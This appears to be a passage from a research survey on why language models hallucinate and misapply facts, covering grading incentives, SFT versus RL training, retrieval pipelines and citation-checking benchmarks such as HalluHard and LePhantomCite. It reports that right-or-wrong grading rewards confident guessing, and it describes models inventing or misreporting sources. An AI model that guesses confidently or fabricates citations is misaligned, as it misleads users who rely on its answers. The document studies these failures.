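Right-or-wrong grading also gives no credit for admitting ignorance. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this scoring encourages hallucinations, which they define as plausible falsehoods. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while "I don't know" earns none, so even a 1-in-365 guess at a stranger's birthday scores higher on average than admitting ignorance. Of ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave no credit for abstaining and the other gave only partial credit. Developers who choose and tune models by these scores will therefore tend to favour models that guess.

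Kalai and colleagues also argue that pretraining itself leads to errors. A model that produced only valid statements could also be used to tell valid statements from errors, by checking which ones it considers likely. They use this to prove that the rate of errors a model generates is at least about twice the rate at which it would misclassify statements, minus some correction terms. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, the error rate should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of the birthdays appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This holds even if the training data contains no errors, but only for a model with well-calibrated probabilities. Later training can break that condition by teaching the model to abstain.

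Both arguments explain fabrication better than they explain invalid inference. A model that has not learned a person's birthday can only guess or abstain, because no pattern connects names to birthdays, whereas a rule of inference is a pattern that recurs in many examples. The proof covers reasoning errors in principle, since it applies to any kind of error, but the result about facts that appear once does not predict how often a model will misapply a rule it has learned.

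Kalai and colleagues give an example of an error made even though the question contained all the information needed. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled out the word and counted correctly. Kalai and colleagues attribute V3's error to a poor model of the task, and note that searching the web might not help with such miscalculations.

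Right-or-wrong grading encourages a model to guess when it is unsure, whether about a winter coat counting as a necessary or about what a real case decided. Guessing about a case may lead it to misreport the source. But if the model overlooks the exception for necessaries and is confident that the buyer can cancel, it will give the same bad advice even when the grading penalizes wrong answers.

### SFT and RL compared in medicine and mathematics

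*KNOWLEDGE or REASONING?*, the source of the eye-drop case, compares the two training methods by scoring facts and reasoning separately. Its medical experiments started from Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. The researchers trained one copy by SFT on about 40,000 clinical questions with worked reasoning, and another by RL on the same questions with only the final answers. The RL reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. For the mathematics experiments, they used a version of Qwen specialized in mathematics.

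The Knowledge Index is again the share of steps whose facts match medical textbooks. Information Gain is the average fall in perplexity per step. To calculate it, the researchers use an untrained copy of Qwen2.5-7B as the second model and measure its perplexity on the correct answer after each step. Perplexity, a measure of uncertainty, equals 1 when the model is certain of the answer and rises as the answer becomes less expected.

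| Training | Knowledge Index, medicine | Information Gain, medicine | Information Gain, mathematics | Accuracy, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 49.7% | 0.39 | 0.13 | 40.5% |
| RL | 60.2% | 0.42 | 0.15 | 61.7% |
| SFT | 63.4% | 0.22 | 0.09 | 51.9% |

The paper concludes that SFT adds knowledge at the expense of reasoning, while RL improves both. The evidence about knowledge is stronger than the evidence about reasoning, because Information Gain does not measure whether a step is valid. When one adds up the changes in perplexity from step to step, all the intermediate values cancel, which leaves:

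Information Gain = (perplexity before the first step − perplexity after the last step) ÷ number of steps

The score therefore depends on how certain the answer leaves the second model and how many steps it takes. A ten-step answer scores half as much as a five-step answer that leaves the second model equally certain. If SFT had only given the medical answers about 1.8 times as many steps, without changing how certain they left the second model, Information Gain would have fallen from 0.39 to 0.22. The paper reports that SFT added redundant steps, so some of the apparent damage to reasoning may be wordiness.

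An invalid argument can also score well. If a model names the right drug but gives a bad reason for it, the second model assigns a higher probability to the right answer, and the score rises.

The Knowledge Index rose after RL even though the reward did not check individual facts. The paper suggests that RL steered the model away from lines of reasoning that contained false facts, without teaching it many new facts. In one example, a patient loses hearing after chemotherapy. The model trained only with SFT blamed carboplatin and misdescribed how the drug works. After further training with RL, it reasoned from an accurate description of cisplatin and correctly chose that drug.

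RL did not always help. On a version of Qwen already trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, adding RL after medical SFT lowered average accuracy from 38.1% to 31.5% and the Knowledge Index from 56.5% to 54.3%. On the ordinary Qwen model, the same sequence raised accuracy from 52.8% to 60.0%, but the Knowledge Index rose by less than a point and Information Gain barely changed, so neither measure explains most of the improvement.

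The paper's text and tables also disagree in places. Accuracy after SFT and RL is 54.06% in the text but 60.02% in the table. The average loss of Information Gain from SFT appears as both 38.9% and 37.1%, and RL's gain in the Knowledge Index as both 12.4 and 10.5 points. The 0.22 for medical SFT matches the average of only three of the table's five benchmarks, while the average in the table is 2.35. These discrepancies don't reverse the main comparison, but they are a reason not to rely on small differences, as is the use of only 7-billion-parameter models from one family.

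### What PRISM found after fine-tuning on mathematics

Wu and colleagues tested whether better reasoning weakens other abilities. They compared three versions of Llama 3.1 8B: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions to GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems, and Meta's general instruction-tuned model. The figures are error rates on PRISM.

| Type of question | Base | Fine-tuned on mathematics | Instruction-tuned |
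|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 95.0% | 89.1% | 95.2% |
| Knowledge errors | 43.2% | 67.0% | 38.6% |
| Missing knowledge | 12.0% | 29.6% | 11.8% |
| Instruction following | 35.3% | 61.9% | 33.8% |

Fine-tuning on mathematics cut the mathematics error rate by about six percentage points but raised the rate of knowledge errors by almost 24. Instruction-following errors rose even more, so the damage was not specific to knowledge. The model may have lost some facts or the ability to recall them, but it could also have failed factual questions while still having the facts, if it answered every question as if it were a mathematics problem.

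This result comes from one small model trained on one narrow dataset, and the model still failed most of the mathematics questions after training. The result is consistent with the medical experiment, in which SFT raised the Knowledge Index. The medical examples contained medical facts, while school mathematics problems contain few facts of the kind PRISM tests.

### Whether reasoning training increases factual errors

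Published comparisons conflict on whether reasoning-focused RL increases hallucination. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports growing evidence that reasoning models hallucinate more, but says researchers still debate whether this is true of models that have completed all training stages.

Two papers reached opposite conclusions about the same pair of models, DeepSeek-V3 and its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1. Li and Ng define hallucinations as factually incorrect or fabricated statements and used TruthfulQA, HaluEval-QA and HalluQA. In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) define hallucination as fabricating unverified information, but they measure it by the share of questions answered correctly on SimpleQA and TriviaQA, which ask for specific facts. Higher scores are better on all five tests.

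| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 53.0% | 45.2% |
| HaluEval-QA | 70.6% | 51.8% |
| HalluQA | 59.1% | 51.1% |
| SimpleQA | 23.8% | 28.5% |
| TriviaQA | 76.8% | 79.0% |

The tests measure different things, so both results could be right. A longer chain of reasoning may help a model recall an obscure name on SimpleQA, but may lead it away from the right answer on HaluEval-QA, where it has to choose between two plausible ones. Li and Ng examined 200 HaluEval questions that V3 got right and R1 got wrong, and traced most of the errors to incorrect reasoning steps. Those steps could include false statements, so the result doesn't show how many of the errors were misapplications. The sample also excludes every question on which R1 corrected V3.

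Some of the other scores are hard to attribute to factual errors. A small model trained to imitate R1 scored 11.6% on HaluEval-QA, where choosing at random between the two answers should score about 50%. The model may often have failed to give a usable answer.

Yao and colleagues found that scores on two factual tests, TriviaQA and SimpleQA, depended on the sequence of training stages. The four models that had gone through both SFT and RL, including R1, beat their non-reasoning counterparts on both, by 0.6 to 4.7 percentage points. Three models trained by RL alone all did worse on TriviaQA, by 5.6 to 29.9 points, and two of them also did worse on SimpleQA. For five models trained by SFT alone, each model's average score on the two tests fell by 0.4 to 9.6 points.

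These differences can't all be attributed to training. For Qwen3-32B, the researchers compared the same model with its reasoning mode on and off. For one of the GLM models, the original base model was unavailable, so they used a different one. An "I don't know" also counts as a failure in the accuracy score, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean more false statements.

Yao and colleagues describe two patterns behind the errors. In "flaw repetition", a model tries several apparently different approaches that all share the same faulty idea. In a "think-answer mismatch", its final answer does not match its reasoning. This mismatch can resemble misapplication, because a model might derive a fact and then give an answer that doesn't take it into account.

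*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) misreports *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* by citing it, together with Li and Ng's paper, as consistently finding that reasoning models hallucinate more. This leaves out the four models that improved.

Rewarding correct facts has a clearer effect than rewarding mathematics. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained three small models by RL to answer factual questions without writing any reasoning. They removed test questions about any fact that appeared in training. On Natural Questions, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 30.2% to 46.4% with RL, while SFT left it at 29.5%. Across the models and the main benchmarks, the average relative gain from RL was about 27%. RL did not meaningfully improve accuracy on SimpleQA, where the models had rarely produced a correct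 answer before training.

Yang and colleagues think that RL mostly made existing knowledge easier to recall. Before training, they asked each model each question 128 times. RL corrected a model's usual answer about 52% of the time if 9 to 16 of those attempts had been right, but only 6% to 13% of the time if none had. Most of the gain therefore came from fixing what Simhi and colleagues call HK+ errors, in which a model answers wrongly despite having the knowledge. The experiment does not test whether the model would then draw the right conclusion from the fact.

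Li and Ng point out that, in theory, a model that always gives the same wrong answer can't learn from an outcome reward, because it never produces a better answer to reinforce. In practice, a model is seldom that certain. When Yang and colleagues trained only on questions that a model had failed in all 128 attempts, about 18% of the data, they still got about 83% of the full improvement. Some right answers eventually appeared during training, and RL made them more common.

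### Rewarding the steps

Training can score the reasoning steps as well as the outcome, as Li and Ng do with Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization (FSPO). A checking model compares each sentence of the reasoning with passages from Wikipedia. A sentence scores 1 if the passages entail it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 if they do neither. The total reward is the final answer's score plus the average sentence score.

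FSPO also changes the advantage of individual sentences. If the passages contradict a sentence in a successful answer, its advantage becomes negative, and if they support a sentence in a failed answer, its advantage becomes positive. This partly fixes the problem in the eight-attempt example, where the final answer determined the advantage of every sentence, good or bad.

In tests on Qwen2.5-7B, FSPO raised the score on HaluEval-QA from 48.0% to 83.0%, on TruthfulQA from 38.2% to 58.4%, and on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, from 35.7% to 75.5%. Much of the MATH-500 gain probably came from training on 8,000 mathematics problems with an ordinary outcome reward. FSPO also beat ordinary GRPO on HaluEval-QA and MATH-500 when both trained on the same data, so the step scores seem to have helped. However, raising the number of factual training questions from 4,000 to 8,000 lowered the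 mathematics score.

However, FSPO rewards true statements rather than valid inferences. Suppose the passages say that minors can usually cancel their contracts, and the model concludes that the seventeen-year-old can cancel her purchase of the coat. The passages neither entail nor contradict this conclusion, so the sentence scores 0 and keeps the advantage assigned to the whole answer. If the final answer matches the reference, training reinforces the unsupported step. The check is closer to a test for misreported sources, because it compares a sentence with a document, but the reward does not depend on whether the model attributed the sentence to that document.

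Using a separate reward for each type of error might work better. The survey on trustworthiness describes a method that trains six process reward models, which score individual reasoning steps, including one for logical errors, one for factual inconsistencies and one for fabrication. This at least lets a developer penalize a bad inference without treating it as a false fact, provided the reward model can detect bad inferences.

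### Rewarding "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues propose changing the incentive to guess by stating in the question the penalty for a wrong answer. If a model should answer only when it is more than t confident, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses t/(1 − t), and "I don't know" earns 0. For t = 75%, the penalty is 3 points. A model that is 60% sure would then expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from guessing, so it should abstain.

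Current models do not adjust well to such penalties. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. With a stated penalty equivalent to 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero and would have done better by refusing every question.

The researchers then had each model answer twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. With no stated penalty, this lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, but raised its score from 0.05 to 0.28 under scoring that deducted one point for each wrong answer. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore have a reason not to adopt the method, even though it reduces false answers. The method is less suited to catching misapplied facts, because a model that overlooks the same exception twice will give the same answer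 both times instead of abstaining.

Other researchers have trained models to abstain. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) adds an RL reward for saying "I don't know" and reports that moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. Its experiments included mathematics problems, so the approach is not limited to questions where the model lacks a fact. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) likewise applied stated penalties to questions that require reasoning, including the grade-school math problems in GSM8K. Its harshest version deducted 100 points for a wrong answer, which makes answering worthwhile only above about 99% confidence.

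Training a model to abstain can prevent a bad conclusion without improving the reasoning behind it. In the coat case, "I don't know" would be safer than telling the buyer that she can cancel. It would be better for the model to ask whether she needed the coat and whether anyone was supporting her, but rewarding it for abstaining does not teach it to ask.

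## What retrieval changes

When the seventeen-year-old asks about her coat, a chatbot that can search can look up the exception for necessaries in section 6712 instead of relying on memory. It must still learn how she lives and decide whether the coat was necessary for her support, and it can't do either from the text of the statute alone.

### From the question to the answer

Retrieval usually has five steps, and the coat case could go wrong at any of them.

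| Step | What happens | A possible failure in the coat case |
|---|---|---|
| Query | The model turns the question into search terms | It searches only for the general rule about minors |
| Search | Software looks for matching passages | The database holds federal law but not California's |
| Selection | Software ranks the passages and keeps the best few | Section 6712 ranks eleventh and the model receives ten |
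| Reading | The model works out what the passages state | It reports that the exception covers only food |
| Use | The model applies the passages to the user's situation | It reports the exception correctly but never asks whether the coat falls under it |

The first four steps supply premises and the fifth applies them. A failed query, search or selection leaves a premise out, and a reading error misreports the source. Misapplication happens in the fifth step, but writing a good query already takes some legal reasoning. For example, a model has no basis for searching for the exception for necessaries unless it first identifies a coat as a possible necessary.

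*GPBam* (Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026) shows how much retrieval depends on the query. Its benchmark consists of 81 practice cases for the German state law exam. A model first rewrites each case as three to five legal concepts or questions. The software then searches by wording and by meaning, merges the two rankings, and by default keeps the top ten passages. Compared with searching for the raw case text, rewriting tripled the share of relevant provisions among the top fifty results. A search of federal law alone could have found at most 54.2% of the provisions in the model solutions, because many of them are state law.

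A search may return passages that match the keywords of the query but not its intent, as a shop's returns policy for coats would here. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) calls this "semantic drift". Some models don't search at all. In *NitiBench+* (2026), a benchmark of questions on Thai law, four of the tested models never used their search tool.

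### Citations with and without web search

HalluHard, the benchmark from Fan and colleagues, measures how search affects citations. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second model writes two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. The instructions require the tested model to cite a source for every factual claim.

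To limit costs, the researchers used 100 conversations in each of the first three domains and sampled five claims from each answer, for at most 1,500 claims per model and domain. A judging model searches the web, reads the full text of sources where it can, and judges separately whether each claim's reference is correct and whether the source supports the claim. For programming, it instead checks whole answers for invented packages and functions.

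Two people checked the judge on more than 120 claims about research papers. The judge agreed with them on 97.0% of references but only 87.9% of content verdicts. The two people agreed with each other on 92.5% of the content verdicts, so some of these verdicts are hard for people too.

The table gives failure rates on the research questions. GPT-5.2 ran in its reasoning mode.

| Model | Type of failure | Without search | With search | Relative reduction |
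|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Reference | 28.1% | 6.4% | 77% |
| GPT-5.2 | Content grounding | 73.8% | 51.6% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Reference | 38.6% | 7.0% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Content grounding | 83.9% | 29.5% | 65% |

Search removed about four-fifths of the reference failures for both models, but it reduced GPT-5.2's content failures much less. Excluding claims that fail both checks makes the contrast sharper. A claim counts as a hallucination if it fails either check, so subtracting the reference failures from the overall rate leaves the claims that cite a correct reference for something it doesn't support. With search, these fell from 45.4% to 22.6% of all claims for Opus 4.5, but only from 47.2% to 46.2% for GPT-5.2, even though GPT-5.2's overall hallucination rate fell from 75.3% to 52.6%.

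One likely reason is that many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open directly from the links they found. A model that sees only an abstract or a search snippet may fill in the details of a paper it has not read. Fan and colleagues also observed that Claude cited more encyclopedia pages, while GPT more often retrieved research papers. Opus 4.5's better result may therefore be partly due to easier sources.

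Both verdicts are strict. A reference fails if any detail is wrong, so not every failed reference is an invented paper. A claim also fails if its source supports only part of it. But most failures do involve fabricated or misreported sources, and they provide little evidence about misapplication. The judge receives statements that the model attributed to a source, so if a model quotes section 6712 accurately and then adds, without a citation, that the buyer can cancel, the judge may never see the faulty conclusion.

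The benefit of search also varied by subject. On medical guidelines, search lowered GPT-5.2's hallucination rate from 74.0% to 48.8% and Opus 4.5's from 85.6% to 29.2%. On legal cases, where most of the questions come from the test of research tools by Magesh and colleagues, search lowered Opus 4.5's rate from 44.8% to 33.0%, but GPT-5.2's rose from 33.5% to 35.6%. That rise is too small to show that search did harm. Without search, moving GPT-5.2 from low to medium reasoning effort raised its legal rate by more, from 28.8% to 33.5%. Still, web access does not guarantee better legal citations. In programming, search halved GPT-5.2's rate, while Opus 4.5's rose from 25.7% to 29.0%.

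Errors also carried over from one turn to the next. On research questions, GPT-5.2 without its reasoning mode gave 166 incorrect references in the first turn and repeated 34 of them in later turns. By then the incorrect references were part of the conversation, and the model could treat them as premises.

### Training a model to use search

*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar shift in Aletheia, Google DeepMind's mathematics agent. Aletheia has separate components for writing, checking and revising a solution. Without tools, the underlying model often invented citations. When asked about a property of a certain knot, for instance, it based its proof on a theorem from a nonexistent paper, which it attributed to two named mathematicians and cited with a journal and page numbers.

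Internet access alone was not enough to stop the model from citing works with made-up titles or authors, but extensive training in search and browsing substantially reduced these errors. In the subtler errors that remained, the model cited real work but misquoted its results.

In one example, on a problem about the divisors of whole numbers, the model cited a 1976 paper by Galambos for a "classical result". It claimed that for almost all whole numbers, if one lists the prime factors in increasing order, each factor beyond a certain point is larger than the product of all the earlier ones. The paper exists but does not contain this result, so the model misreported its source.

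Feng and colleagues give no counts, so the size of the improvement is unknown. Their account suggests why access to search and training in how to use it have different effects. A model with access can look a paper up, but it still has to do so before citing the paper and read far enough to find the theorem.

### The right document and the wrong answer

The direct evidence on misapplication comes from experiments that give the model the right document and count the remaining errors. Few such experiments exist, and most of their scores also include other failures, such as misreading.

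Joren (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, defines context as sufficient if it contains enough information to answer the question. The larger models of the time, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, did very well with sufficient context, but when the context was insufficient they often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Smaller models often hallucinated or abstained even with sufficient context.

*OpenResearcher* (2026) describes a nearly pure case of correct facts misapplied. A search agent had to identify a song from several clues, one of which pointed to the shortlist in a contest to choose Hillary Clinton's campaign song. The agent found a news report listing the shortlist and included the right answer, KT Tunstall's "Suddenly I See", in its notes. Another search result showed that Céline Dion had won the contest. Both facts were correct, but the agent treated being shortlisted as if it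 meant winning. It spent 77 more turns trying to fit Dion's song to the other clues, noted that one of them didn't match, and still gave the song as its answer with 92% confidence.

*DocScope* (2026), a benchmark of questions about long documents, comes closest to measuring such errors because it supplies the facts themselves. Its researchers gave four models the right pages, then the right parts of those pages, and finally the necessary facts as separate statements. The last step improved accuracy most, so extracting facts from the page had been the main difficulty. With every fact supplied, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still got 8.0% of the questions wrong, and Ministral3-8B, a much smaller model, got 21.4% wrong. Missing knowledge can't explain these errors, but some may come from arithmetic, a misunderstood question or a flawed reference answer, so the figures are best read as upper limits on misapplication.

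More can go wrong when a model is given a whole document. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, collected 144 questions about facts that change often, such as sports records. When a model with search gave a wrong answer, they first checked whether it had found the necessary evidence. They then asked it again with only the right documents. If it failed again, they labelled the error "interpretation". If it succeeded, they added the other search results back, and if it then failed, they labelled the error "distraction".

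Of the failures they reviewed, 88.9% for GPT-5.4 and 100% for Gemini 3.1 Pro involved one of these two problems. Failures to search for or find the evidence contributed to 27.8% and 23.1%, respectively. The percentages overlap because one answer could have both kinds of failure. The samples were small. The percentages and significance tests are consistent with 18 failures for GPT-5.4 and 26 for Gemini.

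In a separate experiment, the researchers gave three smaller models only the right documents. GPT-5.4-mini answered 70.8% of the questions correctly, Qwen3.8-27B 70.1% and GLM-4.7-Flash 64.2%. Some of the 29% to 36% of answers marked wrong may have been correct, because the researchers kept the original reference answers, including some that had gone out of date. Their "interpretation" label also covers misreading a table, which is a failure to report the source correctly.

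Adding misleading documents made the results much worse. GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy fell from 70.8% to 64.6% with outdated pages, and to 55.6% when some of the pages answered a slightly different question, such as one about the United States instead of the world. It fell to 43.1% when the researchers mixed in invented claims and old news under new dates, and to 34.0% when they also hid the web addresses.

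These errors are not all the same type. An invented claim gives the model a false premise, but an outdated page may give it a true one. For example, a page may correctly report a record that stood in 2023, and the model then wrongly concludes that the record still stands. Overruled court decisions can lead to the same mistake.

The models could often spot the bad documents when the task required it, but GPT-5.4-mini made less use of this ability when it simply answered the question. When it was first told to judge each document for relevance and reliability, its accuracy on the set with invented claims and visible addresses rose from 43.1% to 57.6%.

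In *When Cases Get Rare*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 639 questions from published reports of unusual patients. They changed details such as the patient's age or added unrelated illnesses, then asked what the doctor should do next. GPT-5.2 answered 56.0% correctly from memory and about 82% with retrieved reports. Missing knowledge therefore explains many of the errors it made from memory, as it did for the prescription warnings.

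Every model still made errors when it received the report the question was based on. For GPT-5.2 and three other general-purpose models, more than 40% of these errors came from doing a different task from the one set, such as adding later treatments when asked only for the next step. Such a plan might be medically reasonable. The reference answer is what one team of doctors did for one patient, so a mismatch doesn't show that the model reasoned badly. Other errors came from failing to extract the answer from the report or from dropping a necessary qualification. Another model categorized the errors, and people only spot-checked its work.

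Small models can also fail by ignoring the retrieved passage. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) classified 2,588 wrong answers that models of up to 7 billion parameters gave when the prompt contained the right passage. Depending on the model, 61% to 100% of these answers had no meaningful overlap with the passage. Ignoring a fact hardly counts as misapplying it, and larger models would probably ignore the passage less often.

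### Applying rules in the prompt

The clearest evidence about applying rules comes from formatting legal citations. The *Bluebook*, the standard American manual, sets out the rules in more than 500 pages. In *Bye-bye, Bluebook?*, Dahl and Martínez (2025) tested models on 914 complete citations. Each question included all the necessary information about the source, so the model only had to arrange it correctly.

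GPT-5.6 Sol produced a correct citation 42.2% of the time from memory and 63.1% of the time when the prompt included the relevant rules and examples. The researchers chose the excerpts themselves, so a failed search can't explain the remaining errors. The effect varied widely by type of source. Accuracy rose from 32.6% to 79.1% on legislative materials but stayed at 10.5% on electronic versions of statutes.

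Dahl and Martínez then used a model to identify the type of source and extract details such as the court and the year, and an ordinary program to apply the formatting rules. This raised accuracy to as much as 85.5%. Given correctly extracted details, the program made no mistakes on the benchmark, so the remaining errors came from the extraction. The comparison suggests that many of GPT-5.6 Sol's earlier errors came from misapplying the rules.

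These errors are misapplications, because the model reached a wrong result from correct rules and facts. However, a citation failed if one word was wrongly in italics, and the main test ran the model without its reasoning mode. Applying formatting rules also doesn't require judgment, such as deciding whether a coat is necessary, so the errors are easy to identify but are weaker evidence about legal advice.

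GPBam tests rules that do need judgment. Its reference solutions average about 7,000 words and cite 52 different provisions, while the case facts cite about four, so the writer has to work out which law governs the case. Zubaer and colleagues gave seven language models the full text of the 91% of cited provisions that their database contained. The essays improved by only 2 to 6 points out of 100. Ordinary retrieval added at most 4.1 points, and for three of the seven models it made no significant difference.

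A small gain from the right statutes could mean that the models applied them poorly, that they had already memorized them, or that a good essay depends on court decisions and methods of argument that no statute contains. The instructions also differed between the two conditions, which makes small differences hard to interpret. Across 32 models, the ability to recite statutes correlated at 0.92 with the quality of essays written without retrieval. Yet supplying the statutes to a weaker model did not make it perform like a stronger one. Perhaps training data that repeats a provision often enough for a model to recite it also contains many examples of lawyers applying it.

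Two other legal benchmarks support the same conclusion, but in less detail. In *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026), which uses Canadian case law, three models answered correctly only 58% to 63% of the time when given the right documents. The researchers examined 25 statements by one model that the documents did not support. About 42% were valid background or concluding remarks. The rest were errors, including misapplied legal tests and statements attributed to the wrong document. An unsupported statement can therefore be a good inference, so counting such statements doesn't measure misapplication either.

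*NitiBench+* compared models that searched for Thai law with the same models when the prompt contained the sections the court had cited. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored slightly higher with its own search than with the court's sections, so better retrieval could do little to improve its score. Most open-weight models scored higher with the sections supplied, but none closed the remaining gap, which the paper attributes to reasoning from the statute to the case.

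### When search is still the weak point

Retrieval remains the larger problem in some settings. *FinRCA-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can find the cause of a problem in financial data. With the retrieval method that worked best for the models, 95 of 437 attempts failed with incomplete evidence and 15 with sufficient evidence. The paper concludes that most of what remains to be fixed is outside the reasoning model.

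The evidence was sufficient in only 79 attempts, and the models got 15 of those (19%) wrong. It was incomplete in 349, and they got 95 of those (27%) wrong. The other nine attempts had technical faults. Complete evidence went with a fairly modest drop in the error rate, though the comparison is rough because the two groups contain different problems. The models also reached the right answer 254 times without sufficient evidence, and scoring only the final answers would give those attempts full credit.

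## What different checks can and cannot catch

The errors a reviewer finds depend on what they check. In the laptop example, a database search would expose the invented court decision but not the misapplied statute.

| Check | Input | Procedure | Output | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | A citation | Look it up in a database | Found or not found | Real sources that the model misreports |
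| Does the source support the claim? | A claim and its cited source | Read the source and compare | Supported or unsupported | Conclusions that have no citation |
| Is each atomic claim true? | A whole answer | Split it into single statements and look for evidence on each | The share of claims with support | Whether the claims together justify the conclusion |
| Does each step follow? | An argument split into steps | Compare each step with the premises it relies on | The faulty steps, if any | False results that the checker does not recognize |
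| Does the formal proof compile? | A theorem and its proof, written as code | A program checks every inference | Accepted or rejected | Whether the code states the theorem its author meant |

Only the step check and the formal check test whether a conclusion follows from its premises. Citation checks, such as those HalluHard's judge performs, look for fabricated and misreported sources.

### Checking citations

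*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, Princeton University, May 2026) tests whether AI can check the citations in legal briefs. Its benchmark, LePhantomCite, has 1,300 excerpts. Of these, 1,000 come from briefs that lawyers filed in US federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, before AI drafting was common. The researchers inserted errors into half of these 1,000. The other 300 excerpts are short summaries of court rulings that language models wrote for an earlier study, and the researchers checked each one by hand.

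The best system was an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5. It could search the web and CourtListener, a free database of US court opinions, and take up to 30 actions per excerpt.

| Type of error | Example | Share the GPT-5 agent found |
|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent citation | A volume and page that match no case | 100% |
| Mismatched case name | The reference for *Cinel v. Connick* under the name *Boone v. Vinson* | 97.1% |
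| Wrong page reference | Page 511 instead of page 514 | 18.2% |
| Altered quotation | "exclusions" in place of "carve-outs" | 82.6% |
| Misrepresented content | A ruling about certain rules, reported as covering any private policy | 84.0% |

Across all types, the agent found 82.8% of the errors. This share is its recall. Its precision, the share of its flags that pointed to real errors, was only 47.6%. The F1 score combines the two:

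F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

This agent's F1 is 60.5%. F1 combines precision and recall and lies closer to the lower of the two, so an F1 far below recall suggests many false alarms. If a set of excerpts contained 100 errors, the agent would raise about 174 flags, of which about 83 would be correct and about 91 would be false alarms.

False alarms would probably make up a larger share of flags in practice, because the researchers put errors into far more excerpts than one would expect in real briefs. If errors were ten times rarer and the agent behaved the same way, only about 8 in every 100 flags would point to actual errors.

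Gaps in the CourtListener database caused some of the false alarms. The test included 129 genuine citations that database searches did not find. The GPT-5 agent flagged 24.0% of them, and an agent built on Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller model, flagged 65.9%. A failed search shows only that the database lacks the source, which may still exist.

Limited access also explains the agent's result on page references. A person with the printed volume could check one by turning to the page. But Liu, Stammbach and Henderson point out in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* that free databases often leave out the official page numbers, so the agent had nothing to compare. The agent caught far more misrepresented content, even though finding that error requires understanding the ruling. All five models did worse on page references than on misrepresented content, although the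 paper's conclusion calls misrepresented content the hardest type of error to detect.

The 84.0% may overstate performance. Of the 300 model-written summaries, 258 were wrong, and they seem to supply most of the benchmark's 416 examples of misrepresented content. A checker that rejected every summary would catch all 258. The researchers also created most of the other errors artificially, for instance by having a model change one or two words in a quotation. They made nonexistent citations by inserting implausible values, and these citations may be easier to spot than the ones chatbots invent. Liu and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over fully to real filings.

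To test whether newer models make fewer citation errors, researchers gave 92 legal drafting tasks to eight versions of ChatGPT, each the free default when it was released, and checked more than 8,000 citations. The GPT-3.5 versions got about 25% of their citations wrong. The error rate fell to 1.23% for GPT-4o in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in November 2025. These rates cover only nonexistent cases and mismatched names, not real cases that a model misreported. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.1, and the study does not show whether the rise continued.

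LePhantomCite has no category for a ruling that a brief describes correctly but that doesn't support the brief's argument. CourtListener doesn't show whether a case is still good law. A brief could quote *Arturo D.*, the overruled California decision on car searches, word for word with the right page number, and none of the five categories would cover the problem.

### Checking each claim

Atomic fact-checking covers a whole answer, including statements that have no citation. Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025), in *FactReasoner*, describe the usual procedure. A language model splits the answer into atomic claims and rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone, for example by replacing "she" with a name. Software then retrieves passages about each claim from Wikipedia or a web search, and a model decides whether they support it. The score is the answer's factual precision:

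factual precision = supported claims ÷ all claims

Suppose an answer about the winter coat makes ten true statements about the buyer and California law, then concludes that she can cancel. No passage supports that conclusion for a buyer in her situation, so the checker should mark it unsupported, and the answer scores 10/11, or 91%. An answer with ten true statements and one trivial wrong date would get the same score, even though the buyer may act on the unsupported conclusion.

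If the software never extracts the conclusion as a claim, perhaps because it reads as advice, the score rises to 10/10. It could be 11/11 if the search finds a page stating that minors can cancel contracts and the checker accepts this as support. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes a similar recurring error, in which the checker treated a statement with several parts as a single claim and approved it on partial evidence.

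FactReasoner extends the usual procedure by estimating how strongly each passage supports or contradicts a claim, and it can also account for contradictions between passages. In one example, a claim has a 32% probability of being true when one passage supports it and another contradicts it more strongly. Adding a third passage that contradicts the second raises the probability to 59%. But FactReasoner doesn't model the links between the claims in an answer, so it cannot show whether the other claims justify the conclusion.

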